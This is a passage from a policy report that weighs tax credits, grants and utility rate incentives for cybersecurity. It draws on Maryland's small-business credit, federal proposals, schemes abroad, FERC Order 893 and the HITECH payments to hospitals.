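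Insurance claims now provide something closer to the right ratio. In 2024, the insurers in Verizon's study began to record separately the income that policyholders lose when another company's systems fail. These losses made up 13 percent of all known losses that year. The figure is useful because it covers thousands of ordinary claims instead of one catastrophe, but it is rough. It could be too high because some of the failures came from faulty software rather than attackers, and 2024 had well-known outages at software providers. However, it also leaves out consumers, uninsured firms and losses above the policies' limits, which could make it too low.

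Some researchers compare security with public health to argue more broadly that outsiders benefit. A vaccinated person protects people who cannot have the vaccine, and a well-protected computer network is one fewer place from which an infection can spread. Dykstra and Yurcik (2026), in *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity*, argue that private firms will therefore buy too little protection and that government must coordinate it. They add that attackers try their techniques on many targets and learn what works, while each defender sees only the attacks on itself. This supports paying for shared data on attacks, which no firm would collect for everyone else. But the analogy doesn't show how large the benefit to others is, and Dykstra and Yurcik stress that nobody knows how many breaches happened last year or how threats spread between organisations.

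### Whether firms respond to incentives

If firms underspend on security because others bear the losses, they should spend more when a law or contract makes them bear those losses themselves. Evidence on whether they do is limited.

Breach-notification laws require a firm to tell people that it has lost their data. The firm then has to pay for the notices and may lose customers, so it bears some of the harm that would otherwise fall on others. The laws also bring more breaches to light, so the number of recorded breaches could rise even if firms protect data better. This makes it hard to tell from the statistics whether they do. The Cyentia Institute attributes part of the early rise in recorded incidents to these laws.

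Investors seem to react little to more general disclosures. Since 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required listed companies to describe in their annual reports how they manage cyber risk. Haapamäki and Sihvonen studied the first year's reports from 3,440 companies and found that companies disclosed more but investors remained indifferent, according to Aalto University's *Companies disclose more on cybersecurity but markets remain indifferent*. A manager who expects investors not to reward a good report has little reason to pay for the security behind it. However, one year of reports may be too little to judge by, and the study did not examine whether security improved.

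Liability rarely costs breached firms much. In the Verizon data, only 6.4 percent of claims include losses from lawsuits and penalties. The median such loss is about $22,000, though the largest exceed $4 million. Lawsuits take years, so the eventual share of claims will be higher. According to The D&O Diary, shareholders who sue have had trouble tying a breach to a measurable loss, particularly when the share price soon recovered. So courts make the firms that could have prevented a breach pay for only a small part of the harm it does to others. These figures cannot show how firms would behave if courts made them pay more.

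Retailers' median loss per incident fell from $6.5 million in 2008 to $142,000 in 2024, while losses in many other industries rose. The Cyentia Institute suspects that the payment-card industry's security rules and the introduction of chip cards helped by limiting how much data a thief could take. If so, a whole industry improved its security under pressure from its business partners. But many small accidental leaks also entered the record over the same period, and these would lower the median even if nothing else had changed.

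Insurers could also reward good security with lower premiums, as Romanosky recommended. In a 2016 passage that OODA Loop quotes, he wrote that more than 70 insurers sold cyber policies in the United States, but there was no evidence yet that firms were improving their security in response. Insurers have gained a lot of experience since then. Because insurance pays for losses, it can also weaken a firm's motive to spend on security, unless the premium closely follows the quality of that security.

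Firms respond most visibly to being attacked. Mutallimov and colleagues found that companies borrowed and invested more after a data breach, though not after ransomware, which mainly cut their earnings. Company accounts don't separate security from other investment, so security may account for only part of the increase. Maréchal and colleagues report that Jensen and Paine found a similar response in American cities hit by ransomware. The cities spent more on computer systems over the next two years while their bond yields fell, which Jensen and Paine attribute to lower risk. These studies don't measure how much more security a firm would buy if a tax credit cut the price by a fifth.

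### The case that firms already spend enough

Murphy and Stone cite a projection of $213 billion in security spending for 2025. The Cyentia Institute estimates that since 2008 the yearly chance of an incident has fallen by at least a third at companies with more than $100 billion in revenue, while it has more than doubled at companies with less than $100 million. Large security budgets might explain the difference, though the Institute says its data cannot identify the cause. If they do, a tax credit that goes mostly to large companies would help the firms that need it least.

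Spending is a poor measure of how well a firm protects itself. A company can buy monitoring software and never look at its alerts, while another can leave a thief less to steal by deleting customer records it no longer needs, which costs almost nothing. Stolen or misused login details remained the most common way into companies' systems between 2016 and 2024, accounting for 43 to 60 percent of the incidents for which Cyentia could identify a method. Dykstra and Yurcik complain that defenders deploy security measures without rigorous evidence that they work across many organisations, but they cite evidence that firms which install security updates faster face less risk. The speed of updating, or the share of accounts with two-factor authentication, would therefore be a better sign of underinvestment than the size of a budget.

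Low spending may even be sensible where security measures do little. Murphy and Stone describe a model by Garfinkel and Dafoe in which attackers and defenders both search for flaws in the same system. When both sides invest little, further investment tends to favour the attacker, because the defender is unlikely to have fixed the flaw that the attacker finds. The defender can hope to find nearly all the flaws only at high levels of investment. Updating most of its machines, for example, may have given a firm very little protection from NotPetya. Microsoft had already released a fix for the main flaw the malware used, but NotPetya could enter through one computer without the fix, take passwords from its memory and spread to computers that had the fix.

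In such cases the early dollars buy little protection and the later ones buy more, the opposite of what Gordon and Loeb assumed. A firm might then rationally spend almost nothing, and a small tax credit would not change that. Only a large subsidy, or a rule requiring the complete measure, would raise its spending past the point where protection starts to work.

Researchers cannot directly observe the ideal level of security spending, so they cannot compare it with what firms spend. The ideal depends on how much one more dollar would reduce the chance of a breach, and researchers see only what a firm did spend. Comparing firms that spend more with firms that spend less can make security look useless or even harmful, because the firms in most danger tend to spend most. To measure the effect of security spending properly, researchers would have to subsidise a random selection of firms and track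 breaches among subsidised and unsubsidised firms for years. They would also have to find the losses of outsiders, many of whom never learn whose breach harmed them.

### The subsidy rates that these losses imply

Calculating the corrective rate requires only the share of the total loss that falls on outsiders, not the ideal level of spending. The table gives that share for the cases with usable numbers. The last column shows it reduced by 21 percent to allow for the ordinary deduction.

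| Evidence | Outsiders' share of the loss | Implied credit |
|---|---|---|
| Insured US business losses in 2024 | about 13% | about 10% |
| NotPetya, low end of the estimate | 28% | 22% |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | under 50% | under 40% |
| NotPetya, central estimate | 80% | 63% |
| NotPetya, high end of the estimate | 89% | 70% |
| CDK Global, 2024 | up to 95% | up to 75% |

The CDK figure counts only the ransom as the company's own loss, so the true share must be lower.

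The middle of this range would be a poor estimate of the national rate. NotPetya and the attacks on CDK and Jaguar Land Rover drew attention because they hurt so many outsiders, which most breaches don't. A firm buys security against all the breaches it might suffer, so the right share is an average over those breaches, weighted by their cost. For an ordinary business, the 13 percent from insurance claims is the most representative number available. It is probably too low for a firm that holds sensitive personal data, because it omits harm to consumers. It may be too high for a firm whose visible defences mainly divert criminals to other firms.

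Rates of 60 percent or more make sense only for firms whose failure would stop many others from working. Even for these firms, the official should check how much the firm itself would lose. If a company would lose $1.58 billion, as Target's fall in earnings suggests, outsiders would have to lose the same amount for the corrective rate to reach 50 percent.

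## Judging the tax credits and deductions that have been tried or proposed

Since 2018 Maryland has offered small firms a tax credit for half the price of the security they buy. Hill, MacDonagh and colleagues evaluated it for the state legislature in *Evaluation of the Credit for the Purchase of Cybersecurity Technology or Services* (2023), and knew of no other state with a similar credit. They found that very few firms used it, and that many of those probably would have bought the same security anyway. Federal proposals for a security credit have not become law, and the best-known foreign schemes subsidise technology in general. Maryland therefore provides the most direct evidence of how firms respond to a tax credit for security, although there is little of it.

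### How Maryland's credit works

A firm with fewer than 50 employees in Maryland can subtract half the cost of security technology or services from its state income tax, up to $50,000 a year. It must buy from a state-approved seller that has its headquarters in Maryland and works mainly in cybersecurity. The seller must also either have less than $5 million in annual revenue, be owned by minorities, women or veterans, or operate in a federally designated "historically underutilized" business zone. The state can approve $4 million of credits a year, but no more than $200,000 for purchases from any one seller.

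Buyers have to spend the money before they can be sure of getting the credit. According to the Maryland Department of Commerce's *Buy Maryland Cybersecurity Tax Credit (BMC)*, a firm checks that its seller still has room under the limit, makes the purchase, applies with an invoice and proof of payment, and waits about 60 days for a certificate to attach to its tax return. If it pays a contract in monthly instalments, only the payments made that year count.

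The credit is not refundable, and the firm must claim it for the year of the purchase. Maryland taxes corporate profits at 8.25 percent, so a corporation needs about $242,000 of taxable profit in the state to use a $20,000 credit in full. To use the $50,000 maximum, it needs about $606,000, which is a lot for a firm with a few dozen employees.

The credit is very generous for a firm with enough profit to use it. Maryland lets the buyer deduct the whole purchase and also keep the whole 50 percent credit, which cuts the after-tax price of security by about 54 percent. Under the corrective formula, a subsidy that large is right only if outsiders bear 54 percent of the harm from the firm's breaches. Based on the insurance claims discussed earlier, outsiders bear about 13 percent of the harm for ordinary businesses.

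### Who claimed it

In 2018, the first year of Maryland's tax credit, 22 firms received a total of $235,324. From 2019 to 2022, an average of 38 firms shared about $444,000 each year, or 11 percent of the money available. By June 2023, the state had awarded $2.1 million to 86 firms. Maryland has more than 100,000 firms with fewer than 50 employees, so fewer than one in a thousand had used the credit.

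The Maryland Department of Commerce's *FY2019 Buy Maryland Cybersecurity Tax Credit Program* lists the first year's awards. The buyers included law firms, investment advisers, a home builder, a metal processor and a pet-boarding business, and their purchases ranged from $998 to $75,000. The average credit through June 2023 was about $11,500, which implies an average purchase of about $23,000, so the $50,000 limit could have affected few buyers. Services accounted for 79 percent of the credits. The law reserves a quarter of the annual budget for services, and Hill and colleagues could find no reason for the rule.

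Customers of one seller, Epoch, received 61 percent of the first year's credits and nearly half of all credits through June 2023, about $1.0 million. In 2019 the state approved $251,048 for purchases from Epoch, $51,048 over the limit, and recovered the excess in February 2020. Hill and colleagues also found inconsistencies in the program's data and questioned whether the state had adequate controls.

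Epoch's customers received only about $143,000 in the first year. For their total to reach $1.0 million by mid-2023, Epoch must have been at or near the $200,000 limit in most of the later years. The limit therefore probably held down the total number of credits. But weak demand explains most of the low take-up, because the customers of all the other sellers together claimed only about $240,000 a year.

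### Why so few firms used it

Hill and colleagues suggest several explanations. Owners may think they don't need security, find it too expensive even at half price, not know about the credit, owe too little tax to benefit, or prefer a seller that the state has not approved. Surveys they cite lend some support to the first two. Only 37 percent of small-business owners thought they were at risk of a cyberattack, and the share who were "very concerned" about cybersecurity fell from 62 percent in 2019 to 42 percent in 2021. The consulting firm McKinsey estimated that smaller companies pay three to five times as much per employee for security tools as larger ones.

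It is unclear which explanation matters most, because nobody asked the firms that did not claim the credit. The pattern of claims suggests that many of them had never heard of it, and that small firms learned of it from the companies selling to them. Epoch advertises on its website that its customers can get the credit and that they have received more of it than any other seller's customers, but the state's tax collector did not list it with the other business credits on its website. Firms in 11 of Maryland's 24 counties and equivalent areas received nothing. These areas included every county on the Eastern Shore, where there were no approved sellers.

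If that is right, a higher rate would achieve little. The credit was already large, and a larger one would not sway owners who don't know about it or who see no danger. It also would not help a firm that cannot spare $23,000. Poor information and lack of cash appear to be common among the firms Maryland was trying to reach, and a tax credit is poorly suited to solving either problem.

### Whether the credit paid for purchases that would have happened anyway

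The most useful evidence on whether the credit increases spending comes from its $200,000 limit per seller. Once a seller's customers have used up that amount, later buyers get no credit. Officials told the evaluators that these buyers typically went ahead with the purchase because they had already signed a contract. This suggests that the credit led to little additional spending.

This is not proof, because a firm might have signed expecting the credit and learned only afterwards that the seller had reached its limit. To know what the credit changed, the state would have to compare firms that knew they would get it with similar firms that knew they would not, and it has not done so. The evaluators base their conclusion mainly on the fact that this is a volume credit. Nine companies had claimed the credit in five or more years, and the state was probably paying half of a regular bill for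 some of them.

The value the state gets from a credit depends on how much of the subsidised spending is additional, meaning that it would not have happened without the credit. If half is additional, a 50 percent credit costs the state $1 for each additional dollar spent on security. If only a tenth is additional, the cost is $5. The evaluators had no data to estimate this share, but the behaviour of buyers who missed out on the credit suggests that it was low.

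They also could not say whether the firms that claimed the credit had fewer breaches. Buyers do not have to report anything after they claim, and the 2018 law set no goal for judging the results. The state's commerce department wrote in its 2022 annual report that "any assistance rendered through it to any Maryland business counts as a successful outcome". Even with good records, the program may have been too small to show an effect. The Cyentia Institute estimated that a typical firm has a 9.3 percent chance of an incident each year, so 40 claimants would have about four incidents a year. If the credit had cut that to two, nobody could have distinguished the drop from chance.

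The commerce department's answer reflects the credit's second purpose, which is to help Maryland's security companies. The two purposes can conflict, since a firm that replaces a Virginia supplier with an approved Maryland one earns a credit even if it ends up no better protected. More than 500 cybersecurity organisations operate in Maryland, but only 25 sellers had approval in July 2023, so the rule excludes most local suppliers too. The rule also carries a legal risk, because the US Constitution restricts state laws that favour local companies. Maryland's attorney general warned in 2018 that a court might strike down the credit, though he did not think it clearly unconstitutional.

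Hill and colleagues advised the legislature to consider ending the credit and to look at other ways of helping small firms, such as grants. If the legislature kept the credit, they wanted it to state the credit's purpose, measure the results, favour new spending, offer more to industries at greater risk, and count the credit as taxable income. Taxing the credit would lower the subsidy from 54 percent of the after-tax price to 50 percent.

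### The attempt to repair it

Maryland's commerce department responded to the low take-up by asking the legislature to expand the credit. The proposal, Senate Bill 25 and its companion House Bill 290, would have made the credit refundable, opened it to firms of any size, and raised the limit for each seller from $200,000 to $1 million. It would also have allowed sellers with revenue of up to $10 million, stopped reserving part of the budget for services, and ended the program after 2030. The amended text, the Maryland General Assembly's *Income Tax* (2026), kept the 50 percent rate, the $50,000 limit per buyer, and the $4 million budget.

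A refundable credit would have reached firms with little or no profit, and the higher seller limit would have ended the shortage at the most popular sellers. The bill also stated a purpose, as the evaluators had advised. But it did not favour new spending, and opening the credit to larger firms would have made that problem worse. Because the credit covers only the first $100,000 of purchases, a company that already spends $300,000 a year with approved sellers would collect $50,000 and gain no reason to spend more.

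The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026) estimated that the bill would reduce state revenue by about $3.6 million in its first year. The estimate assumes that firms would claim the full $4 million, roughly nine times as much as before. They could have done so without the credit reaching many new sellers, since the new limit would have let the customers of four sellers claim all of it.

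The Senate passed the bill 41–0 on 17 February 2026, but it died in the House Ways and Means Committee, according to LegiScan's *MD SB25* (2026). Similar bills had failed in 2025, and a 2019 bill to remove the employee limit passed the Senate but failed in the House. In late October 2026 the credit was still available on its original terms, and some sellers had already reached their limit for the year.

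### Federal proposals

Members of Congress and federal officials have discussed tax breaks for security since at least 2009. In 2011, a task force of House Republicans led by Mac Thornberry suggested offering tax breaks, lighter regulation and protection against lawsuits to companies that adopt certain security standards, according to Federal News Network's *House Committee mulls incentives for companies to boost cyber defenses* (2011). The most thorough official review came in 2013, after President Obama, in Executive Order 13636, directed the departments of Commerce, Homeland Security and the Treasury to recommend incentives for companies that run critical infrastructure to adopt the Cybersecurity Framework, a new set of voluntary security standards.

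The US Department of Commerce asked companies for ideas and received many. The Department of Commerce's *Discussion of Recommendations to the President on Incentives* describes several:

- A trade group for technology companies wanted officials to explore a refundable credit for security investments.
- A council of financial firms proposed making the cost of complying with the Framework deductible, or letting firms spread the deduction over several years. Firms can already deduct most of these costs, and spreading the deduction would usually make it worth less.
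- The same council suggested credits for infrastructure owners and for the firms that connect to their networks, if both adopted the Framework. This had a better economic rationale, because each firm's protection would also help the others on the network.
- A company called Voxem proposed lower capital gains taxes for people who own shares in companies that take part.

The Commerce Department recommended no further consideration of any of the tax incentives it reviewed. Companies disagreed about which would work, and the department saw little evidence that a credit for security research would lead firms to adopt the Framework soon. It doubted that a tax cut for shareholders would do enough for the company itself. It also could not estimate the cost without knowing how many firms would take part. This last objection is weaker than the others, because a fixed annual budget like Maryland's caps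 the cost.

The Department of Homeland Security's *Incentives Study Analytic Report* (2013) compared ten kinds of incentive. It ranked tax incentives below grants, and below letting regulated utilities recover security costs through their prices, because a tax incentive repays a firm only after it has spent the money. It also warned that taxpayers would overpay firms that were already close to meeting the standards. But the rankings were qualitative judgments about how likely firms were to adopt a Framework that did not yet exist, so they do not show how much safer any incentive would make a company. The delay in repayment is also mainly a problem for firms that are short of cash, unlike large banks or telephone companies.

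The Department of Homeland Security's *Incentives Study* (2013) recommended six options for further work, and tax incentives were not among them. Four of the six, including faster technical help and preferences in government purchasing, ranked no higher than tax incentives for effectiveness but would have cost the government less. The Treasury examined seven options and kept five for further consideration. According to Hunton's *Obama Administration Releases Incentive Reports on Cybersecurity* (2013), the three reports that the White House published that August pointed to eight areas for possible incentives, which did not include taxes.

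Later proposals were narrower. The Data Breach Insurance Act, which Representative Ed Perlmutter introduced in 2016, would have given businesses a tax credit for 15 percent of their data breach insurance premiums if they complied with the Framework or a similar standard. Only that condition could have improved security, but a firm paying $20,000 in premiums would have saved $3,000, which is unlikely to cover the cost of meeting the standard. The bill would therefore have rewarded mainly firms that already complied.

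A 2024 draft bill from Representative Scott Fitzgerald would have given defence contractors with fewer than 50 employees a tax credit of up to $50,000 for the cost of a security assessment and of fixing the gaps it found (Edwards 2024, *Draft Bill to Grant CMMC Tax Credit to Small Businesses*). The Defense Department was then preparing to require contractors to prove their security through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification program. Supporters hoped to include the credit in the large tax bill that Congress took up in 2025, but it was not in the final law, Public Law 119-21.

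This design was better than Maryland's in one respect, because an assessor would first have identified what the firm lacked. It also addressed an external harm, because stolen defence designs hurt the country more than they hurt a small supplier. But a firm that needs certification to keep its contracts will pay for it with or without a credit. The credit might mainly have kept some small suppliers from leaving defence work, which may be a good reason to offer it but is a different goal from raising security.

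Interest in tax incentives continues. NSTAC (2024), the presidential advisory committee, found that market forces alone would not lead private infrastructure owners to protect themselves as well as national security requires. CyberScoop reported that the committee wanted the White House's cyber office to study tax deductions and grants with industry. The committee also found that many infrastructure companies did not know about the free help the government already offers, so they might not know about a federal credit either, as happened with Maryland's.

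### What other tax incentives suggest about the response

Because there was so little evidence on security, the 2013 reviewers looked instead at tax breaks for research and business equipment. Treasury's tax staff summarised the findings in an appendix to the longer Department of Homeland Security study. Economists measure the response to such tax breaks with a price elasticity, the percentage by which spending rises when the price falls by 1 percent. For research, the staff cited estimates of about 0.1 in the short run and just under 1 in the long run. For investment in general, one literature review put the range at 0.5 to 1, while another team found only 0.25 for equipment.

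The table shows what each response would mean for a 20 percent volume credit, if the elasticity is the same at every price.

| Elasticity | Where the estimate comes from | Additional spending per dollar of credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Research, short run | 11 cents |
| 0.25 | Equipment, low estimate | 27 cents |
| 0.5 | Investment, bottom of the usual range | 53 cents |
| 1 | Research in the long run, and investment at the top of the range | about $1 |

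When the elasticity is below 1, the firm uses part of the credit to reduce its own spending on security. A credit that adds less than a dollar of security spending per dollar of credit can still be worthwhile, because the money firms keep is a transfer, not a loss to society. But the government has to raise that money through taxes, which have costs of their own.

These figures may be too high for security. The Treasury staff noted that companies may relabel ordinary spending as research to qualify for a credit, and one of the studies they cited suggests that much of the measured response comes from shifting money between qualifying and non-qualifying research. Ordinary spending would also be easy to relabel as security, because a new laptop, a cloud storage contract and a network upgrade all have security features, and a supplier can write the invoice to emphasise them.

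Higher prices can also absorb part of a credit. One study in the Treasury review found that research incentives tend to raise researchers' salaries more than the amount of research. Security workers are scarce too. Hill and colleagues cite an estimate that Maryland had enough to fill only 68 percent of its security jobs. In the short run, a large credit for security services might let existing specialists charge more without giving firms much more protection. Maryland's program was too small to have this effect, but a national program might be large enough.

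The review also helps to explain why so few small firms claimed the credit in Maryland. Companies with losses tended not to use the faster write-offs that Congress offered in the early 2000s, and another study found that a company's cash flow strongly affected whether it could use investment incentives. Both findings support making the credit refundable.

### Subsidising workers, and two schemes abroad

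Oklahoma gives its tax credit to workers instead of buyers. Software and cybersecurity employees can claim up to $2,200 a year with an accredited degree, or $1,800 with a certificate from a state technology centre. In a draft evaluation, the state found that each dollar of credit was associated with between $2.73 and $3.29 in state tax revenue from the employees who claimed it. It calculated that the credit would pay for itself if at least 30.4 percent of claimants were working in Oklahoma because of it, and acknowledged that some of the jobs would have existed anyway. The 30.4 percent figure corresponds to revenue of $3.29 per dollar of credit. At $2.73, the share would have to be about 37 percent.

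That calculation measures whether the state gets its money back, not whether Oklahoma's companies are harder to hack. Many claimants may write software unrelated to security. Still, training or attracting more security specialists would ease the shortage that could lead sellers to raise prices when buyers receive a credit.

Japan made security a condition of a tax break for data systems. Under its Connected Industries incentive, in force from 2018 to 2020, a company that invested at least ¥50 million in systems for sharing and using data could take a 3 percent credit, or 5 percent if it also raised wages enough. It could instead write off an extra 30 percent of the cost in the first year. To qualify, it needed a government-approved plan and a security specialist's confirmation that the system was adequately protected.

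On a ¥100 million project, the 3 percent credit was worth ¥3 million. A company that was going to build the system anyway would spend up to that amount on added protection to pass the check, even if the protection brought it no other benefit. It gained nothing by spending more than the check required, so the scheme didn't reward spending regardless of results. But the scheme could not affect companies that weren't planning a large data project, and the protection it produced depended on how strict the specialist was.

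Australia's Small Business Technology Investment Boost gave businesses no reason to prefer security over other technology. Those with annual turnover below A$50 million could deduct an extra 20 percent of what they spent on digital technology, including computers, websites and security systems, on up to A$100,000 of spending a year. A laptop earned the same bonus as a backup system. For a company taxed at 25 percent, the bonus was worth 5 cents per dollar spent, or at most A$5,000 a year. The government announced the scheme in March 2022, but Parliament did not pass the law until June 2023, days before the period for qualifying purchases ended. For most of that period, businesses could not be sure they would receive the bonus.

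### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Rate | Who qualifies | What is bought | Cap | Take-up and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, since 2018 | 50% credit, not refundable | Firms with fewer than 50 employees in the state | Security technology and services from approved local sellers | $50,000 per buyer; $200,000 per seller; $4m in total a year | 86 firms and $2.1m by June 2023; evaluators advised considering an end to it |
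| Maryland's 2026 bill | 50% credit, refundable | Firms of any size | As above, from a wider group of local sellers | $50,000 per buyer; $1m per seller; $4m in total a year | Died in a House committee |
| Oklahoma | Fixed credit | Software and cybersecurity employees with set qualifications | Nothing; the credit rewards work in the field | $2,200 per employee a year | Pays for itself if 30–37% of claimants are there because of it |
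| US Data Breach Insurance Act, 2016 | 15% credit | Businesses that comply with the Framework or a similar standard | Data breach insurance | – | Never became law |
| US draft bill for defence contractors, 2024 | – | Firms with fewer than 50 employees | Security assessments and repairs | $50,000 | Left out of the 2025 tax law |
| Japan, 2018–2020 | 3–5% credit, or 30% extra first-year write-off | Companies with an approved plan investing at least ¥50m | Data systems that pass a security check | Credit limited to a share of the company's tax | Security effect unmeasured |
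| Australia, 2022–2023 | 20% bonus deduction, worth about 5% | Businesses with turnover below A$50m | Digital technology, including security | A$100,000 of spending a year | Security effect unmeasured |

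## Judging grants and other public payments for security

Governments can support security outside the tax system through grants, which Maryland's evaluators named as an alternative to the state's tax credit. They can also let a regulated company charge its customers more, attach security conditions to money they already pay to hospitals, or do some of the security work themselves. The United States has tried all four methods, with very different results.

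### Grants to local governments and small utilities

The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, which Congress created in 2021, offered states $1 billion over four years. Private firms cannot apply. States must direct at least 80 percent of the money to local governments, including school districts and local public authorities. These bodies pay no income tax, so an ordinary tax credit would be useless to them.

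A state must first submit a cybersecurity plan and describe the projects it wants to fund. Local governments then apply to the state, which decides what to offer. Pennsylvania's current round covers only security assessments and pays by reimbursement, according to the Pennsylvania Emergency Management Agency's *Apply for a Cybersecurity Grant*. A town there, like a buyer in Maryland, therefore has to find the cash first.

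Recipients must also pay part of the cost. OpenGrants reported that their minimum share started at 10 percent and reached 30 percent in 2024 and 40 percent in 2025. Governments running a project together paid 30 percent in 2025. At the 2025 rate, a county running a $100,000 project alone must find $40,000. The rising share prepares recipients to fund the work themselves after the grants end, but it is hardest on governments that are short of cash. Total funding was also shrinking. The 2025 round offered $91.75 million in 56 awards, according to HigherGov's *Fiscal Year 2025 State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2025). Four-fifths of that, divided among the country's roughly 90,000 local governments, is about $800 each.

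The program paid out money slowly. By August 2024, nearly three years after Congress created it, the Department of Homeland Security had provided $172 million to 33 states and territories for 839 projects, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. GAO found that the department had let states apply before their project details were ready but withheld the money until they supplied those details. Some officials also blamed the delays on inexperienced grant staff and high turnover.

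The largest category of projects, at $42 million, was identifying risks, which means finding out what systems a government has and where they are vulnerable. Another $22 million went to detecting attacks and $20 million to protecting systems, StateScoop reported. Starting with the risks is sensible for a town that does not know its weaknesses, but someone still has to fix them.

Nobody has measured whether the grants reduced breaches. Officials have instead told Congress what they bought with the money or which attacks they stopped. One said his government had blocked seven major attacks, Governing reported. Tennessee's chief information officer, Kristin Darby, testified that the program had helped secure nearly 90,000 devices on local networks, and that many local governments could not have done this on their own, according to MeriTalk's *State Tech Officials Urge Congress To Renew Cybersecurity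 Grants*. If she is right, most of Tennessee's spending would not have happened otherwise, unlike most of Maryland's. But officials asking for more money have a reason to believe the grants were needed.

There are also reasons to doubt that all of it was additional. Other federal grants had already provided at least $827 million for the security of state, local, tribal and territorial governments between 2019 and 2022, according to GAO's *Federal Grants*. Officials in some states told the auditors that they would continue their projects with other federal grants or their own funds. Some of those projects might have started without the program, although a town that can afford a system's upkeep may still have needed help to install it.

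With a 40 percent match, each additional dollar of security costs the federal government 60 cents if none of the projects would have happened without the grant, and $1.20 if half would have happened anyway. A 20 percent volume credit would cost about $1.90 per additional dollar if firms' response to it were at the low end of the usual range for ordinary investment incentives. Before administrative costs, the grants would cost less per additional dollar than the credit if at least a third of the projects would not have happened without them.

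Congress has since extended the legal authority for the grants only through September 2026 and provided no new money, according to Route Fifty's *State leaders renew call for cyber grant program's renewal* (2026). The House passed a longer renewal, the PILLAR Act, in November 2025, but the Senate did not pass it. In June 2026 a coalition of state and local associations asked the Senate for $300 million for one year, according to Quinlan's *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities* (2026). Officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still pressing for renewal in November, according to StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026). Money from earlier years is still reaching local governments, and Wisconsin opened a round of applications in August 2026.

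The 2021 law also gave the Department of Energy $250 million over five years for rural and municipal electric utilities. Cooperatives, city-owned utilities and small investor-owned utilities can apply, and they can spend the money on technology, training or membership of a group that shares information about attacks. The department ran part of the program as a prize competition. Utilities won cash and expert help first for committing to improve their security, then for making a plan, and finally for carrying it out. This suits utilities with no security specialist, because they get help before they have to choose what to buy.

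### Letting utilities charge their customers more

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates what American utilities charge for sending electricity across state lines. It normally lets a utility recover running costs, such as training or a software subscription, from customers in the same year, without earning a profit on them. Spending on lasting assets, such as power lines, goes into a "rate base", on which the utility earns a return.

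In April 2023, on instructions from Congress, FERC issued Order 893, *Incentives for Advanced Cybersecurity Investment*, which lets utilities treat some security expenses as capital investments, like power lines. The utility spreads the cost over up to five years and earns a return on the part customers have not yet paid. If a utility spends $1 million on security, customers would ordinarily pay $1 million that year. Under the order, with a 10 percent return, they could pay $200,000 a year for five years, plus 10 percent of the balance outstanding at the start of each year, which adds $300,000 in total.

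The incentive uses no tax money, so it needs no budget from Congress and works for utilities that owe no tax. Customers pay for it, and they are largely the people who would lose power after a successful attack. Ohio's consumer advocate objected that customers would pay more over time than if the utility recovered the cost at once. The commission replied that customers gain from paying later, and both points are correct.

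The incentive is so weak because the return mostly compensates the utility for waiting for its money. If its capital also costs 10 percent, it gains nothing. If the allowed return is one percentage point higher than the cost of capital, it gains $30,000 over five years. FERC estimated that an application would take $7,280 of staff time and each annual report $3,640. One application and five reports would cost $25,480, leaving the utility less than $5,000 of the $30,000.

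FERC expected 50 applications a year from about 1,669 eligible utilities. By late September 2024, 17 months after the order, none had applied, according to Morgan Lewis' *Why Haven't FERC Cybersecurity Incentives Incentivized Cybersecurity Investments by Electric Utilities?* (2024). The law firm blamed the small reward, the short list of investments FERC had approved in advance, and the risk of legal fees if someone contested an application.

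A more basic problem is that many of these utilities can already pass the whole cost of security on to their customers. Californian participants in the case argued that utilities could readily recover the fees for an information-sharing program without an incentive. Security costs almost nothing to a utility that recovers every dollar, so something else, such as a shortage of skilled staff, is probably limiting its spending.

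FERC had considered a larger reward of two extra percentage points of return on shareholders' money invested in security, but dropped it to protect customers. Commissioner James Danly dissented, calling the final rule "a tepid response to a clear Congressional mandate". He also objected that it excluded more than 2,500 companies that sell power at market prices. One utility, AEP, suggested a smaller bonus of perhaps half a point on its whole transmission system. On $1 billion of shareholders' money, that would be worth $5 million a year. This would attract applicants, but the utility would earn it no matter how little it spent on security.

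The order is better than Maryland's credit at excluding spending that would have happened anyway. With few exceptions, a utility cannot claim for anything it began more than three months before applying, or for anything the law already requires. Training for a new system may qualify, but an annual refresher course may not. The three-month allowance lets a utility deal with an urgent flaw before applying without losing the incentive, although it earns nothing on money spent before the incentive takes effect. Without such an allowance, an incentive can make firms less secure for a while by giving them a reason to delay purchases until they get approval.

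The incentive ends as soon as the investment becomes mandatory, because customers would otherwise pay extra for protection the utility has to buy anyway. EEI, a trade group for utilities, objected that this would discourage early adopters, and the objection has merit. Regulators are more likely to require measures that work well, so a utility that chooses an effective one may lose its reward sooner.

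This is happening to one of the two kinds of investment that FERC approved in advance, software that watches for suspicious activity inside a utility's own network. Shortly before issuing Order 893, FERC told the industry's standards body to write a rule requiring this monitoring for the most important systems. It approved the rule in 2025, as it explained to the White House budget office. The requirement takes effect after about three years, and many utilities have two more years to comply, according to Inside Privacy's *FERC Finalizes New Internal Network Security Monitoring Requirements for Bulk Electric Systems*. Until then, a utility that installs the monitoring early can still apply for the incentive, but the mandate will eventually lead utilities to install it without one.

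FERC also declined to check whether the investments work, reasoning that good defences deter attackers, so nobody can know which attacks they prevented. Danly wanted to let utilities propose rewards tied to the number and severity of incidents. That would at least pay for results, but serious incidents are rare enough that a utility might earn the reward through luck, or by failing to notice that hackers had got in.

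### Paying hospitals first and penalising them later

Most American hospitals are nonprofit or public and owe no income tax, but nearly all of them take Medicare, the public insurance program for older people. Congress used public insurance to reach them in the HITECH Act of 2009. From 2011, Medicare and Medicaid, which insures people with low incomes, paid hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic patient records and use them in specified ways. Each recipient also had to attest that it had done a security risk analysis, a review of how patients' data might be exposed, and was correcting the weaknesses it found.

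The payments came to more than $35 billion. In 2015, Medicare began cutting its payments to hospitals that did not comply. These hospitals now lose three-quarters of the yearly increase in their Medicare payment rates for inpatients. If the increase is 3 percent, a hospital with $100 million of this revenue loses $2.25 million. A hospital that might have ignored a modest bonus would find a loss of that size hard to ignore. The government could also announce the penalty years ahead, while it was still paying hospitals to prepare.

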